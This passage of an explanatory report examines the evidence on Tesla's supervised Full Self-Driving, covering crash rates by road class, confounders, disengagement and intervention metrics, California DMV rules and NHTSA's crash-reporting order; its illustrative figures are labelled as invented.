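| Local access | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% | 21–55% |

FSD has the lower rate on every class of road, and the differences are too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. The highway result also agrees with Koopman's calculation from Tesla's public figures from November 2025, which gave FSD an advantage of 1.8 times over manually driven Teslas, although he did not accept that the data were sound enough to support that figure.

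Across the four classes, FSD had 382 collisions and manual driving had 12,668, and FSD's overall rate is 61% lower. Part of that difference comes from the mix of roads. If FSD's miles were spread across the classes in the same proportions as the manual miles, its rate would be about 48% lower. The raw figures suggest that cars on FSD go 2.5 times as far between major collisions, and the adjusted ones suggest a little under twice as far.

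The adjustment also depends on the number of road categories. With only two, highway and everything else, FSD's adjusted advantage is 53%. Splitting the second category into three lowers it to 48%, because FSD's non-highway miles are disproportionately on arterials rather than local streets, where crashes are most frequent. More categories might lower it further, since two roads in the same category can be very different and drivers may prefer to use FSD on the easier one.

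Tesla could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the driving, such as how many unprotected turns a trip involved. It argues that road class is a meaningful stand-in for complexity but accepts that it cannot rule out differences within a class.

The cars differ as well. Tesla restricted the FSD group to cars with Hardware 4, its newer computer, because that is the version it wants to sell in Europe. The manual group also includes older Teslas with older cameras and computers. Some of FSD's advantage may therefore come from the newer cars.

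### When drivers choose to switch it on

The hardest problem is that drivers chose when to use FSD, rather than being assigned to use it at random, and they have good reasons to choose differently on easy and difficult roads. Cicchino reviews research showing that people use driver assistance less on sharper curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road. Goodall points out that Autopilot drivers often switched the system off to change lanes or prepare for an exit, both of which are riskier than staying in lane. Koopman mentions reports that FSD also turns itself off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too. If the car then crashes in the glare more than five seconds after FSD turns off, the crash counts against manual driving.

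The people who drive with FSD may also differ from those who drive manually. Koopman divided the roughly 6.4 billion miles that owners had then driven on FSD by the 2.9 million American cars equipped for it, and got about 2,200 miles per car over its whole life. Most of those cars' driving was evidently still manual, and owners who never paid for FSD added only manual miles. Those who did pay may be older, richer or more careful. In the figures Goodall uses, drivers aged 16 to 24 crash 2.8 times as often per mile as those aged 40 to 54.

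Such differences could account for an advantage of 48% even if no single one were very large. Suppose FSD miles were 20% less risky because of better weather and light, another 20% because of lighter traffic, and another 20% because of who was driving. The crash rate would then be 49% lower (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51) with no contribution from FSD. These percentages are invented, and nobody has shown that the real ones are so high or all favor FSD. Some drivers may switch FSD on because they are exhausted or drunk, and Koopman cites anecdotal reports of drunk drivers doing so. Those riskier miles would make FSD look worse than it is.

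Tesla could remove several of these differences by comparing each car's crash rate with FSD on and off, using only miles on the same class of road. The vehicle would be the same in both cases and, in most households, so would the driver. Tesla could also check whether people who use FSD a lot have fewer crashes than other Tesla owners when they drive by hand. If they do, they are probably safer drivers to begin with, and the 48% overstates what FSD contributes. Tesla's American safety figures include neither comparison.

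### What happened to Autopilot's advantage

An earlier Tesla statistic shows how much such corrections can matter. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer then at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, analyzed the quarterly Autopilot figures from July 2018 to March 2021. In the raw figures, Teslas on Autopilot crashed 43% less per mile than Teslas using only active safety features.

Tesla did not publish the mix of roads, so Goodall took it from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that tracked 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, over 323,384 miles. Drivers covered 93% of their Autopilot distance on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of their manual distance. He took the difference in risk from the study of 3,500 drivers, who crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off the freeway as on it. He then recalculated both of Tesla's crash rates as if 28% of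 the miles had been on freeways, the share in that study.

For the first quarter of 2021, adjusting for road mix raised Autopilot's rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles. The manual rate barely changed, from 48.8 to 49.5, because its mix of roads was already close to the national one. The adjustment shrank Autopilot's apparent reduction in crashes from 51% to 22%. The adjusted reduction averaged 10% over all 11 quarters, and in two of them Autopilot's crash rate was slightly higher than the manual rate.

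Goodall also corrected for age. A survey of 424 Tesla owners suggested that few were under 25, the age group with the most crashes. Reweighting to match the ages of all American drivers raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. This correction matters more for comparing Teslas with the general public than for comparing Autopilot with manual driving, since he applied the same owner ages to both driving modes.

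Goodall acknowledges that his analysis depends on several assumptions. He treated every road with a limit of 55 mph or more as a freeway, relied on a small group of cars driven largely around Boston, and assumed that the difference in risk between roads is the same for Tesla drivers as for everyone else. The 10% is therefore approximate, and it can't be applied to FSD, whose mix of roads is much closer to that of manual driving. Correcting for road type removed most of Autopilot's advantage but only about a fifth of FSD's.

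Goodall's *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) documented how Tesla replaced its three categories of driving with two and rewrote past reports to match. When the new FSD figures came out in November 2025, he said that "on the surface it looks like FSD is performing fairly well", but that he had very little faith in the numbers because of what he called Tesla's past deceptions (The Verge Today's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*). His distrust is a reason to want the underlying data, but it does not identify an error in the new figures.

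### What insurers' researchers have found

Researchers outside the car industry have tested simpler driver-assistance systems with data that no carmaker controls. The most thorough work comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, and its sister organisation HLDI. They studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. Some had partial automation, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the one ahead, while others had only emergency features.

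HLDI compared insurance claims in 2021. Automatic braking with collision warning reduced claims for damage to other people's property in both groups of vehicles, but adding partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction. IIHS (2024) notes that HLDI could not tell what kind of road a crash happened on, so thousands of low-speed scrapes might have hidden a benefit on highways.

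Cicchino, who leads research at IIHS, looked for that hidden benefit. She collected police-reported crashes from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 and kept only the types that lane-centring and distance-keeping could plausibly prevent: rear-end crashes in which the studied car struck another, and unintended lane departures. She adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex.

On limited-access highways, Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with automatic braking alone. Cicchino also found that they had 43% fewer on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system. ProPILOT could hardly have prevented more crashes where it was mostly off, so something else about those cars or their drivers must explain at least part of the difference.

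Headlights were one possible explanation for the Nissan Rogue results. Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better of two headlight packages. They had 25% fewer lane-departure crashes than Rogues with lane-departure prevention alone, and the difference was 43% on highways in the dark. Among the BMWs, partial automation was associated with 11% fewer lane-departure crashes, but the confidence interval ranged from a 32% reduction to a 17% increase.

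The evidence supports a more cautious conclusion than that of IIHS's president, David Harkey, who called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". Cicchino knew which cars had the system but not when it was on, so any real effect would look smaller in her data. She cites a study in which owners who used GM's Super Cruise had it on for 40% of the miles where it was available. If a system prevented a quarter of lane-departure crashes while in use, and drivers used it for 40% of their highway miles, the cars would have only 10% fewer such crashes. Cicchino found almost exactly that reduction for the BMWs, but her study was too small to distinguish it from no effect.

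Other research on partial automation is also inconclusive. A 2022 study that Cicchino reviews found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between GM cars with and without Super Cruise. Another found that drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving by hand in similar conditions.

None of these studies tested FSD, which attempts turns, traffic lights and city streets that the older systems never handled. FSD could therefore prevent more kinds of crash, but it also has more opportunities to cause them. The studies' most useful lesson for FSD is the need for checks like the one on slow roads. Without that check, Cicchino writes, it would have been easy to conclude that ProPILOT was reducing crashes.

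### Not shown to be safer, and not shown to be less safe

The claim that FSD causes crashes needs its own evidence, though critics sometimes infer it from Tesla's failure to prove that FSD prevents them. Koopman writes that a fair comparison in similar conditions might or might not find FSD more dangerous. Benedetti told Reuters that his own threefold figure does not mean FSD is three times safer, because other flaws remain.

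Motorhead goes further and calls FSD "less safe than humans". In crash reports to NHTSA for January to September 2026, the blog counts 414 off-highway crashes that involved Tesla driver assistance and set off airbags, up 186% on a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. The increases are alarming, but people were also driving many more miles on FSD, and it's impossible to tell from counts alone whether the crash rate rose. Even if it did, FSD would not necessarily be worse than human drivers. In the July figures, cars on FSD went 5.5 million miles per major collision, and that distance would have to fall by more than half to reach the 2.2 million that Tesla reported for manual driving in February.

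The growing share of FSD miles driven off the highway would also account for part of any decline in miles per major collision. Motorhead calculates that this share rose from 36% to 42%. If crash rates on each kind of road had stayed at their November 2025 levels, that rise alone would have reduced the overall figure from 5.1 million miles to about 4.8 million.

There is better evidence that driver assistance can contribute to particular crashes. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents in the US, concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, had contributed to two fatal crashes. Findings like these show that such a system can do harm, and how, but not how many other crashes it prevented. FSD could cause some crashes that an attentive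 driver would have avoided and still prevent a larger number by tired or distracted drivers.

On the public evidence, Teslas using FSD have about half as many major collisions per mile as manually driven Teslas on the same classes of road. Supervised FSD may well account for some of that difference, but Tesla has not published the data outsiders would need to separate its effect from those of newer cars, easier trips and different drivers. A favourable average also doesn't show that the system is acceptable. As Koopman points out, NHTSA can require a recall over a specific dangerous behaviour whatever the overall crash rate, and FSD has already had such a recall.

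## What do disengagement and intervention rates measure, and who publishes them?

The crash rate of supervised cars leaves out every mistake that a driver corrected in time. In July 2025 a Tesla Robotaxi in Austin failed to stop for a railway crossing as a train approached, and the safety monitor on board had to stop it. *‘Elon is gambling’* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that the passenger mentioned this in an online post. The car hit nothing, so no crash count includes the event, and NHTSA has declined to collect data on near misses, which leaves a count of interventions as the only measure that would include it.

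### Who takes over, and why

Either the driver or the car can end a stretch of automated driving, for reasons ranging from an imminent crash to a coffee stop.

| Reason | Who starts it | Example | What it reveals about the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| System fault | Car | Sun glare blinds a camera | A limit of the hardware or software |
| Inattention | Car | The driver ignores repeated warnings | Nothing about how well it drives |
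| Danger | Driver | The car begins to run a red light | A failure that could have caused a crash |
| Discomfort | Driver | The car dithers at a junction | Perhaps a weakness, perhaps the driver's taste |
| Route choice | Driver | The driver prefers another street | Little, unless the car was lost |
| End of trip | Driver | The driver parks by hand | Nothing |

When the system shuts off because the driver isn't paying attention, Tesla treats it as the driver's fault and counts it against them in *Safety Score Beta*, its rating of how safely owners drive.

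A driver's reasons for intervening are hard to establish afterwards. Someone who brakes for a pedestrian can't know whether the car would have braked half a second later. In 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) drafted rules that would have made testing companies give the software version and choose a cause for each disengagement from a long list, including faulty perception, faulty prediction, bad weather and the actions of other road users. The categories still appear in the DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the last draft of the revised rules, but the DMV dropped them before it adopted the rules.

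### How the definition changes the rate

Suppose a driver covers 10,000 miles with FSD, and FSD disengages 1,000 times. The driver parks by hand 500 times, changes the route 200 times and takes over out of discomfort 240 times. FSD shuts itself off 40 times. The other 20 times, the driver steps in because of danger, and in five of those cases the car would otherwise have crashed.

| What counts | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
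|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 10 |
| Everything except ends of trips | 500 | 20 |
| Everything except ends of trips and route changes | 300 | 33 |
| Shutoffs by the car, and danger | 60 | 167 |
| Danger only | 20 | 500 |
| Only crashes that the driver prevented | 5 | 2,000 |

These numbers are invented, but every row describes the same driving, and the result varies 200-fold.

The rate also depends on the driver's temperament. A nervous driver might have seen danger 60 times instead of 20, which would cut the "danger only" figure from 500 miles to 167 with no change in the software. A driver who never watched the road would record no interventions, even when one was needed to prevent a crash.

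Easy routes have a similar effect. If software needed a critical intervention every 1,000 miles on highways and every 100 miles in town, an owner who drove 90% of their miles on highways would average one every 526 miles. An owner who drove 90% in town would average one every 110 miles.

### California's disengagement reports

The best-known public record of disengagements comes from California. From 2014, the state required companies testing automated driving systems on its public roads, with or without a safety driver, to report their disengagements every year. In the last full reporting year, which ended in November 2025, permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Companies did not have to report disengagements in commercial services run under deployment permits.

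The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined disengagements fairly narrowly, as cases where the technology failed or safe operation required the test driver to take over. Yet when the DMV abolished the reports, it described them as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions" (California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*). These two descriptions would produce very different counts, and a company that reported every precautionary takeover would have looked worse than one that followed the narrower wording. The DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies, but journalists and analysts often used them that way.

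For each disengagement, companies had to report the type of location (interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility), who initiated it, and a plain description of the cause. They reported miles only as a monthly total for each car. A reader could count a company's disengagements on rural roads but could not calculate the rate per mile, because nobody outside the company knew how far its cars had driven there.

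Tesla had a testing permit but hardly used it. For 2016 it reported 550 miles and 182 disengagements, or one every three miles. For 2019 it reported about 12 miles, and for each year from 2020 to 2024 it reported no miles.

California's disengagement reporting rules did not cover customers' cars running FSD because the state's definition of an autonomous test vehicle excludes driver-assistance systems that cannot drive "without the constant control or active monitoring of a natural person". The reports covered only systems at Level 3 and above, so Tesla did not have to report any disengagements from the billions of miles its customers drove with FSD.

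The revised rules give the DMV slightly more freedom to question how a company classifies its cars. The department may now use any relevant information to decide whether a car is at Level 3 or above, including the company's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage.

### What California collects instead

The state approved the new rules on 28 April 2026, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced. They replace disengagement reports with several narrower measures:

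- **System failures:** cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably.
- **Hard braking:** cases in which the system slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.
- **Immobilisations:** cases in which a driverless car gets stuck and needs a person to move it.
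- **Miles and crashes:** monthly or quarterly mileage, and crash reports in the format that NHTSA uses.

Police can also issue notices for traffic violations by automated cars, which the company must pass on to the DMV.

Crash reporting under the new rules began at once, with monthly reports from testing companies starting on 26 August 2026 and the first quarterly reports on deployed cars due by 30 September, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

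The California DMV said disengagement reports had given it no meaningful insight into safety because they mixed failures with routine and cautious takeovers. Commenters on the draft had also complained about the burden of reporting harmless events. Both are reasonable objections to a single total, but the new measure may leave out important safety problems. If a test driver brakes because the software has misjudged a gap, it is unclear whether the software malfunctioned, since every component may have worked as designed. Companies could again interpret the definition differently.

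The new reports give the coordinates of each system failure during testing to within about 10 metres, so a reader could tell which road it happened on. The mileage reports still give only totals. Companies can also redact what they consider confidential business information from the public versions.

None of this applies to FSD as a Level 2 system. If Tesla sold a Level 3 version in California, it would have to report each time a driver took over because of a system failure. For privately owned cars, however, the California DMV does not require the date, time or location, so the public might learn how many failures there had been but not whether they happened on freeways or in school zones.

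### What Tesla has said about miles between interventions

Tesla has never published how many miles FSD drives between interventions, although its executives have often cited improvements in that figure. In September 2024 the company began monthly progress updates, which included claims such as a fourfold gain in miles between disengagements. According to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data*, Tesla gave neither the starting figure nor the resulting one, and it stopped the updates after two months, having missed several of its targets.

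Tesla made its boldest claims on an investor call that October. In Tesla's *TSLA Q3 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), Musk predicted that version 13 would go five or six times as far between interventions as version 12.5, and that the improvement over the whole of 2024 would be "at least three orders of magnitude", or a thousandfold. He expected FSD to surpass humans on this measure in the second or third quarter of 2025. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software then and still does, said that with version 12.5, miles between critical interventions had already increased a hundredfold since the start of the year.

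Data that volunteers collect from their own cars do not show a hundredfold improvement. The volunteers averaged 183 miles between critical disengagements on version 12.5. If that were a hundredfold gain, the average would have been less than two miles at the start of 2024, but the volunteers had already recorded about 208 miles on version 11.4.4. Tesla may have measured the gain from an early, unstable build of version 12, or defined critical interventions differently. People outside the company cannot tell without the starting figure.

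Version 13 also fell short of the forecast improvement of five or six times, according to the volunteers' figures. In early 2025, Electrek calculated a gain of about 2.7 times, to 489 miles.

Elluswamy said that to drive without supervision, FSD would need to go as far between critical interventions as people go between collisions, which Electrek puts at 700,000 miles. This is a demanding standard, because many critical interventions would not have ended in a crash. If one in ten would have, software with a critical intervention every 70,000 miles would crash about as often as people do by Electrek's figure. But in July 2025, when Musk had expected FSD to be overtaking humans, the volunteers' figure was about 340 miles between critical interventions.

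Tesla has its own intervention figures. Former employees told Reuters that screens in its Utah office, where hundreds of workers labelled driving footage to train the software, showed miles between interventions.

Tesla also has video that could help it separate dangerous interventions from trivial ones. A group informally known as the "trauma team" reviewed near misses with pedestrians, and two former employees recalled clips of drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise people in crosswalks. Reuters did not see the footage, and labellers saw only the clips that managers assigned them, so their accounts can't show how common such failures were.

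### The volunteer tracker

The most widely cited alternative is the FSD Community Tracker, run by Elias Martinez, one of the first FSD beta testers. Volunteers record disengagements and classify them as critical or non-critical. Critical disengagements involve safety, such as when the driver takes over to avoid having an accident, running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. Non-critical ones include taking over because the car is in the wrong lane or as a courtesy to another driver. In the tracker, "intervention" means a smaller correction, such as a light tap on the accelerator.

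Volunteers log problems on the car's screen during the drive and upload them later. The site recognises its top contributors each week. Musk has twice shared the results approvingly. A Volkswagen executive has praised the tracker as a benchmark, according to Hetzner.

The volunteer samples are small. By mid-2025, volunteers had logged 40,000 miles on version 13.2.9, averaging 342 miles per critical disengagement. In the year to February 2026, Tesla's American and Canadian customers drove 40,000 miles on FSD about every five minutes.

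At one critical disengagement every 342 miles, 40,000 miles would include about 117. Earlier releases of version 13.2 had averaged more than 500 miles between critical disengagements, over a slightly larger total distance, and Electrek concluded that FSD was getting worse. If the disengagements were independent, chance would not usually produce a difference this large. They may not be independent, because one volunteer could log the same failure every morning at a difficult junction on the way to work.

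The tracker's figures rose sharply with version 14. In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, the blogger Roth analyzes the underlying data and puts version 13.2.9 at 395 miles per critical disengagement and version 14 as a whole at about 1,950 by June 2026, roughly a fivefold gain. The figure for an early release, 14.1, briefly reached 9,300 city miles before falling steeply, and some critics took the fall as proof that FSD had deteriorated. Roth attributes the peak to a handful of early users with unusually clean drives.

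Tesla had given owners across North America a free trial, so Roth also tested whether inexperienced drivers had lowered the later figures. Leaving out volunteers with fewer than 50 miles changed the share of trouble-free drives by at most half a percentage point. Of the 387 volunteers, only 17 had usable records of critical disengagements on both versions 13 and 14, and 12 of those 17 did as well or better on version 14.

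Those 17 drivers all had at least one critical disengagement on each version, because the data didn't give usable rates for anyone else. Roth notes that this leaves out drivers whose problems disappeared. It also leaves out drivers whose problems began with version 14.

For version 14, 76% of the volunteers' records contain no critical disengagement. Roth takes this as a sign of reliability, but short records would also produce it. If FSD needs a critical intervention every 1,950 miles, a volunteer who logs 200 miles has a 90% chance of recording none.

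The tracker's reported figures for city driving and for all roads are also hard to reconcile. Fortune (2025) reported in January that counting only city driving reduced the tracker's figure to 40 miles per critical intervention. Electrek gave 489 miles for all roads at about the same time. Even with no critical disengagements on highways, both figures could be right only if city driving made up no more than 8% of the miles, and Roth puts the city share at about 62%. The 40-mile figure may therefore have included non-critical disengagements.

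The tracker's biggest weakness is that its volunteers are self-selected. They are mostly enthusiasts, they decide what counts as critical, and nobody checks their judgement against video. The tracker is still reasonable evidence that version 14 needs far fewer safety interventions than version 13, because a fivefold change is hard to explain by a shift in who took part. It is poor evidence for the exact rate, and poorer still for the rate on any particular kind of road.

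Roth projects that FSD will reach 48,000 miles per critical disengagement around 2031, which he treats as equivalent to Waymo's record when it removed its safety drivers. The projection is based on six data points, and by 2032 the top of its uncertainty range is about a hundred times the bottom. It also compares volunteers' judgements with Waymo's reports, which may have defined critical disengagements differently.

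### Road tests and record runs

Professional testers can apply one definition throughout a drive, which volunteers can't be relied on to do. In September 2024 AMCI Testing, an American vehicle-testing firm, published the best-known independent test of FSD. Its drivers covered more than 1,000 miles using versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3, in cities and on freeways, mountain roads and rural highways. They intervened more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles.

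For version 12.5, the tracker's volunteers averaged 183 miles between interventions they judged critical, 14 times AMCI's figure. The two results need not conflict, because AMCI counted interventions generally, not just critical ones. AMCI's test predates versions 13 and 14, so it is now useful mainly as history.

Other tests are designed to find a particular failure. The Dawn Project, a campaign group critical of Tesla, broadcast videos of Teslas on FSD passing school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Two former Tesla employees told Reuters they had seen similar clips at work, which makes it harder to dismiss the videos as staged. Such tests can show that a failure happens, but they don't measure how often it happens.

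At the other extreme, *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) reports that a lidar salesman from Washington state has reached 20,000 miles in his Model 3 without intervening. The run is impressive and would have been hard to imagine with the software AMCI tested, but people hear about it because it is exceptional. If FSD needed a critical intervention every 1,950 miles on average, and a million owners each drove 20,000 miles, about 35 of them would need none by luck alone. An owner trying to set a record also has a reason to choose easy routes and tolerate behaviour that would make another driver brake.

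### Replaying an intervention in simulation

The number of interventions matters less than how many of them prevented a crash. Roth calculates that there are about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major collision on FSD. He combines Tesla's crash rate with the volunteers' disengagement rate, so the two rates come from different drivers. If every one of those disengagements prevented a major collision, the software alone would have one about every 1,950 miles. If only one in 100 did, it would have one about every 190,000 miles.

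Engineers can narrow this range by replaying each intervention in a simulator:

1. They take the car's recording of the seconds around the takeover and rebuild the scene, with the position and speed of everyone nearby.
2. They remove the driver's action and let the software continue from that moment.
3. They simulate how other people would have reacted. The recorded movements are not enough, because a cyclist who rode on safely after the driver braked might have swerved if the car had kept going.
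4. They run the scene many times with slightly different reactions. If 30 runs out of 100 end in a collision, the intervention counts as 0.3 of a crash.
5. They add up these fractions and the real crashes, and divide by the miles driven.

Waymo published an analysis of this kind in 2020. In a little over 6 million miles, nearly all with a safety driver, its cars had 18 real contacts with vehicles, people or objects. Using simulation, Waymo counted another 29 that the safety drivers had prevented, so a count of real contacts alone would have missed more than half of the total.

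The answer depends heavily on the third step. Many dangerous situations end harmlessly if the simulated drivers around the car brake promptly, but more end in crashes if those drivers are slow. FSD is also hard to simulate because it drives from camera images. Once the simulated car leaves the real car's path, the simulator has to generate convincing video from positions where no camera recorded.

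A company that runs its own simulations also has an interest in finding that disengagements would have ended harmlessly. California's new rules address this by requiring companies to report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations". Simulated replays are therefore more useful when reported alongside the raw count of disengagements than when used to exclude events from it. Outsiders would also need to see how well the simulator reproduces crashes and near misses whose outcome is known.

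### Should Tesla publish its rates?

Interventions are far more common than crashes, so they can reveal a change much sooner. In the year to February 2026, American and Canadian customers drove about 12 million miles and had two or three major collisions a day on FSD. At the rate volunteers reported for version 14, the same driving would produce about 6,000 critical disengagements a day. Tesla could use this data to compare wet rural roads with dry ones, or a new release with the last, within days or weeks. Proving a low crash rate on each kind of road would take far more driving.

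Supporters of publishing the data also argue from principle. Martinez told Hetzner that data from cars on public roads should not be proprietary. As California prepared to allow tests without a driver on board, John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog argued that companies' crash and disengagement reports let the public see how far the technology had come, according to Automotive Testing Technology International.

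Disengagement and intervention rates are better suited to tracking one company's software over time than to ranking companies by a single figure. The usual objection is that companies would game the numbers by testing on easy roads or defining disengagements narrowly, which is a strong argument against such rankings. But if Tesla kept the same definition and published miles and interventions for each road class, the data would show a shift to easier roads.

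The more serious worry is that drivers will hesitate to intervene. A test driver whose employer wants a good figure may brake a moment later, and in a dangerous situation that delay can cause a crash. Publishing the figures could increase this pressure, but Tesla already puts some on its customers. In May 2026 it began showing them how many miles their car had driven since the last intervention, as Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter* reports. The counter gives owners a small reason not to brake when they have a long streak.

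Tesla could reduce the pressure by publishing totals for the whole fleet and removing the personal counter. It could also separate takeovers prompted by danger from those made for comfort or navigation, so that a cautious driver's habits would not count as software failures. According to Roth, Tesla has collected structured reasons for disengagements since version 14.3.2, so part of this sorting is already under way.

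## What must companies report to NHTSA, and what is left out?

Tesla publishes fleet-wide crash averages but no intervention rates, so anyone who wants to examine individual FSD crashes depends on the reports that carmakers file with NHTSA under its Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021. NHTSA's older early-warning system for vehicle defects receives reports only quarterly, and those reports don't identify cars with driver assistance, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency's 2026 case for continuing the order. In an April letter, IIHS (2026) called the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

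The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

### Who must report, and when

The order applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in spring 2026. They include carmakers, suppliers of driving software and parts, and operators of automated fleets. Car owners and independent dealers have no duties under it. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA has investigated Tesla for late filing.

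A company has to report a crash only if the system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if the car rejected it. NHTSA's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) says the 30 seconds allow for the handover between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is in control. Tesla uses a five-second window for its own statistics, so the same crash can count as an FSD crash in the federal data and a manual one in Tesla's.

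The order defines a crash as any impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A car can count as involved without touching anything. If FSD brakes sharply and the two cars behind collide, Tesla may have to report the crash because the braking contributed to it or allegedly did.

The deadline runs from the day the company has notice of the crash, not from the crash itself. Notice means information from any source and in any form, such as data from the car, a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. The company can't wait to verify the facts before it reports.

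This definition is strict about what a company must do with information it has, but does not require it to look for more. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, cites the two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated. Ford learned of one, in San Antonio, two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other, in Philadelphia, after a month, when the board's investigators contacted it. Ford was collecting data on BlueCruise's performance, but had not designed its data collection programs to send crash data. Tesla's cars send an alert when they detect an impact, so Tesla usually has notice much sooner.

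### Which crashes count

Whether a company must report a crash, and how quickly, depends on the type of system and on the outcome:

| Outcome | Level 2 system, such as FSD | ADS, such as Waymo's |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Someone goes to hospital for treatment | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
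| An airbag deploys | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs a tow, with none of the above | No report | Within 5 days |
| Property damage of more than $1,000, with none of the above | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

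The injured person can be anyone in the crash, and the airbag can be in any of the vehicles. If a Tesla on FSD hits another car and only that car's airbags deploy, Tesla must report the crash.

NHTSA requires more reporting from ADS companies because their systems do all the driving. A prototype counts as an ADS if its developer intends it to become one, even with a safety driver on board. But Tesla sells FSD as a Level 2 system and reports its crashes under the Level 2 rules.

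The tow-away rule makes the biggest practical difference. Many crashes leave a car undrivable without setting off an airbag or sending anyone to hospital, and companies do not have to report these crashes for Level 2 systems. Tesla's American average counts vehicles in tow-away crashes, but the federal reports no longer cover all tow-away crashes involving FSD, so they cannot be used to check Tesla's safety claims on that measure.

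### Two crashes under the rules

Suppose a car misjudges a gap on a city street and scrapes a parked van, causing $700 of damage and no injuries. If the car was on FSD, Tesla doesn't have to report the crash. If it was a driverless taxi, the operator must report it by the 15th of the following month, because the taxi hit another vehicle. If the van had instead rolled into the taxi and done the same damage, neither system's crash would have to be reported. If the scrape had bent a wheel so badly that the car needed a tow, the taxi's operator would have five days to report it, but Tesla still wouldn't have to.

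Suppose a driver on FSD takes the wheel because the car is drifting towards the wrong lane, and 12 seconds later hits a cyclist. No airbag fires, and an ambulance takes the cyclist to hospital. Tesla must report the crash because FSD was on within the previous 30 seconds. If Tesla learns of it from the police on 4 June, the report is due by 9 June, even if that is a weekend. If Tesla then hears on 20 June that the cyclist has died, it must file an update by 15 July, because injury severity is one of nine items that companies must keep current.

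This crash would not appear among FSD's major collisions in Tesla's published figures, because no restraint deployed and FSD had been off for more than five seconds.

### What NHTSA changed in 2025

The first versions of the order set much tighter deadlines. The August 2021 version gave companies one day to report crashes it listed as urgent and required an update after ten days, according to the law firm Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). By 2023, NHTSA had relaxed this to a single report within five days for crashes that were reportable only because an airbag deployed or a vehicle was towed. It kept the one-day deadline for crashes involving deaths, hospital treatment or vulnerable road users.

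The 2025 amendment gave companies five days for all of these. In its supporting statement, NHTSA says the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about serious crashes. NHTSA lost little by waiting, and companies now have more time to get the first report right.

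In June 2025, NHTSA also narrowed the range of crashes that companies must report. They no longer have to report a Level 2 crash if the only reason for reporting it was that a vehicle was towed, and ADS companies no longer have to report every minor crash. Companies also don't have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. When a carmaker and a software supplier both know about the same crash, usually only one of them has to report it.

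The changes make it risky to compare totals from before and after June 2025, because a fall in Level 2 reports could reflect only the loss of tow-away reports. Counts of airbag crashes are safer to compare, since companies had to report those under both versions. The blogger Motorhead used airbag crashes to show a steep rise in Tesla's numbers during 2026, so the dropped tow-away rule does not explain it.

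### Why the counts can't rank companies

NHTSA expects about 3,704 initial reports of Level 2 crashes a year from 43 companies, and 5,425 reports of ADS crashes from 67. The ADS count is higher, even though there are far fewer driverless cars than the millions of cars with Level 2 systems, partly because the reporting rules for ADS are broader. Nearly half of the ADS reports, 2,615, are monthly reports of crashes that only damaged property, which a carmaker would not have to report for a Level 2 system.

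Comparisons between makers of Level 2 systems are hardly more reliable. NHTSA warns on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a carmaker with advanced telemetry may report more crashes because it learns of more. A carmaker without such telemetry may not learn that driver assistance was on unless the owner mentions it.

An invented example shows how badly the counts can mislead:

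| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 4 billion | 400 million |
| Reportable crashes | 800 | 160 |
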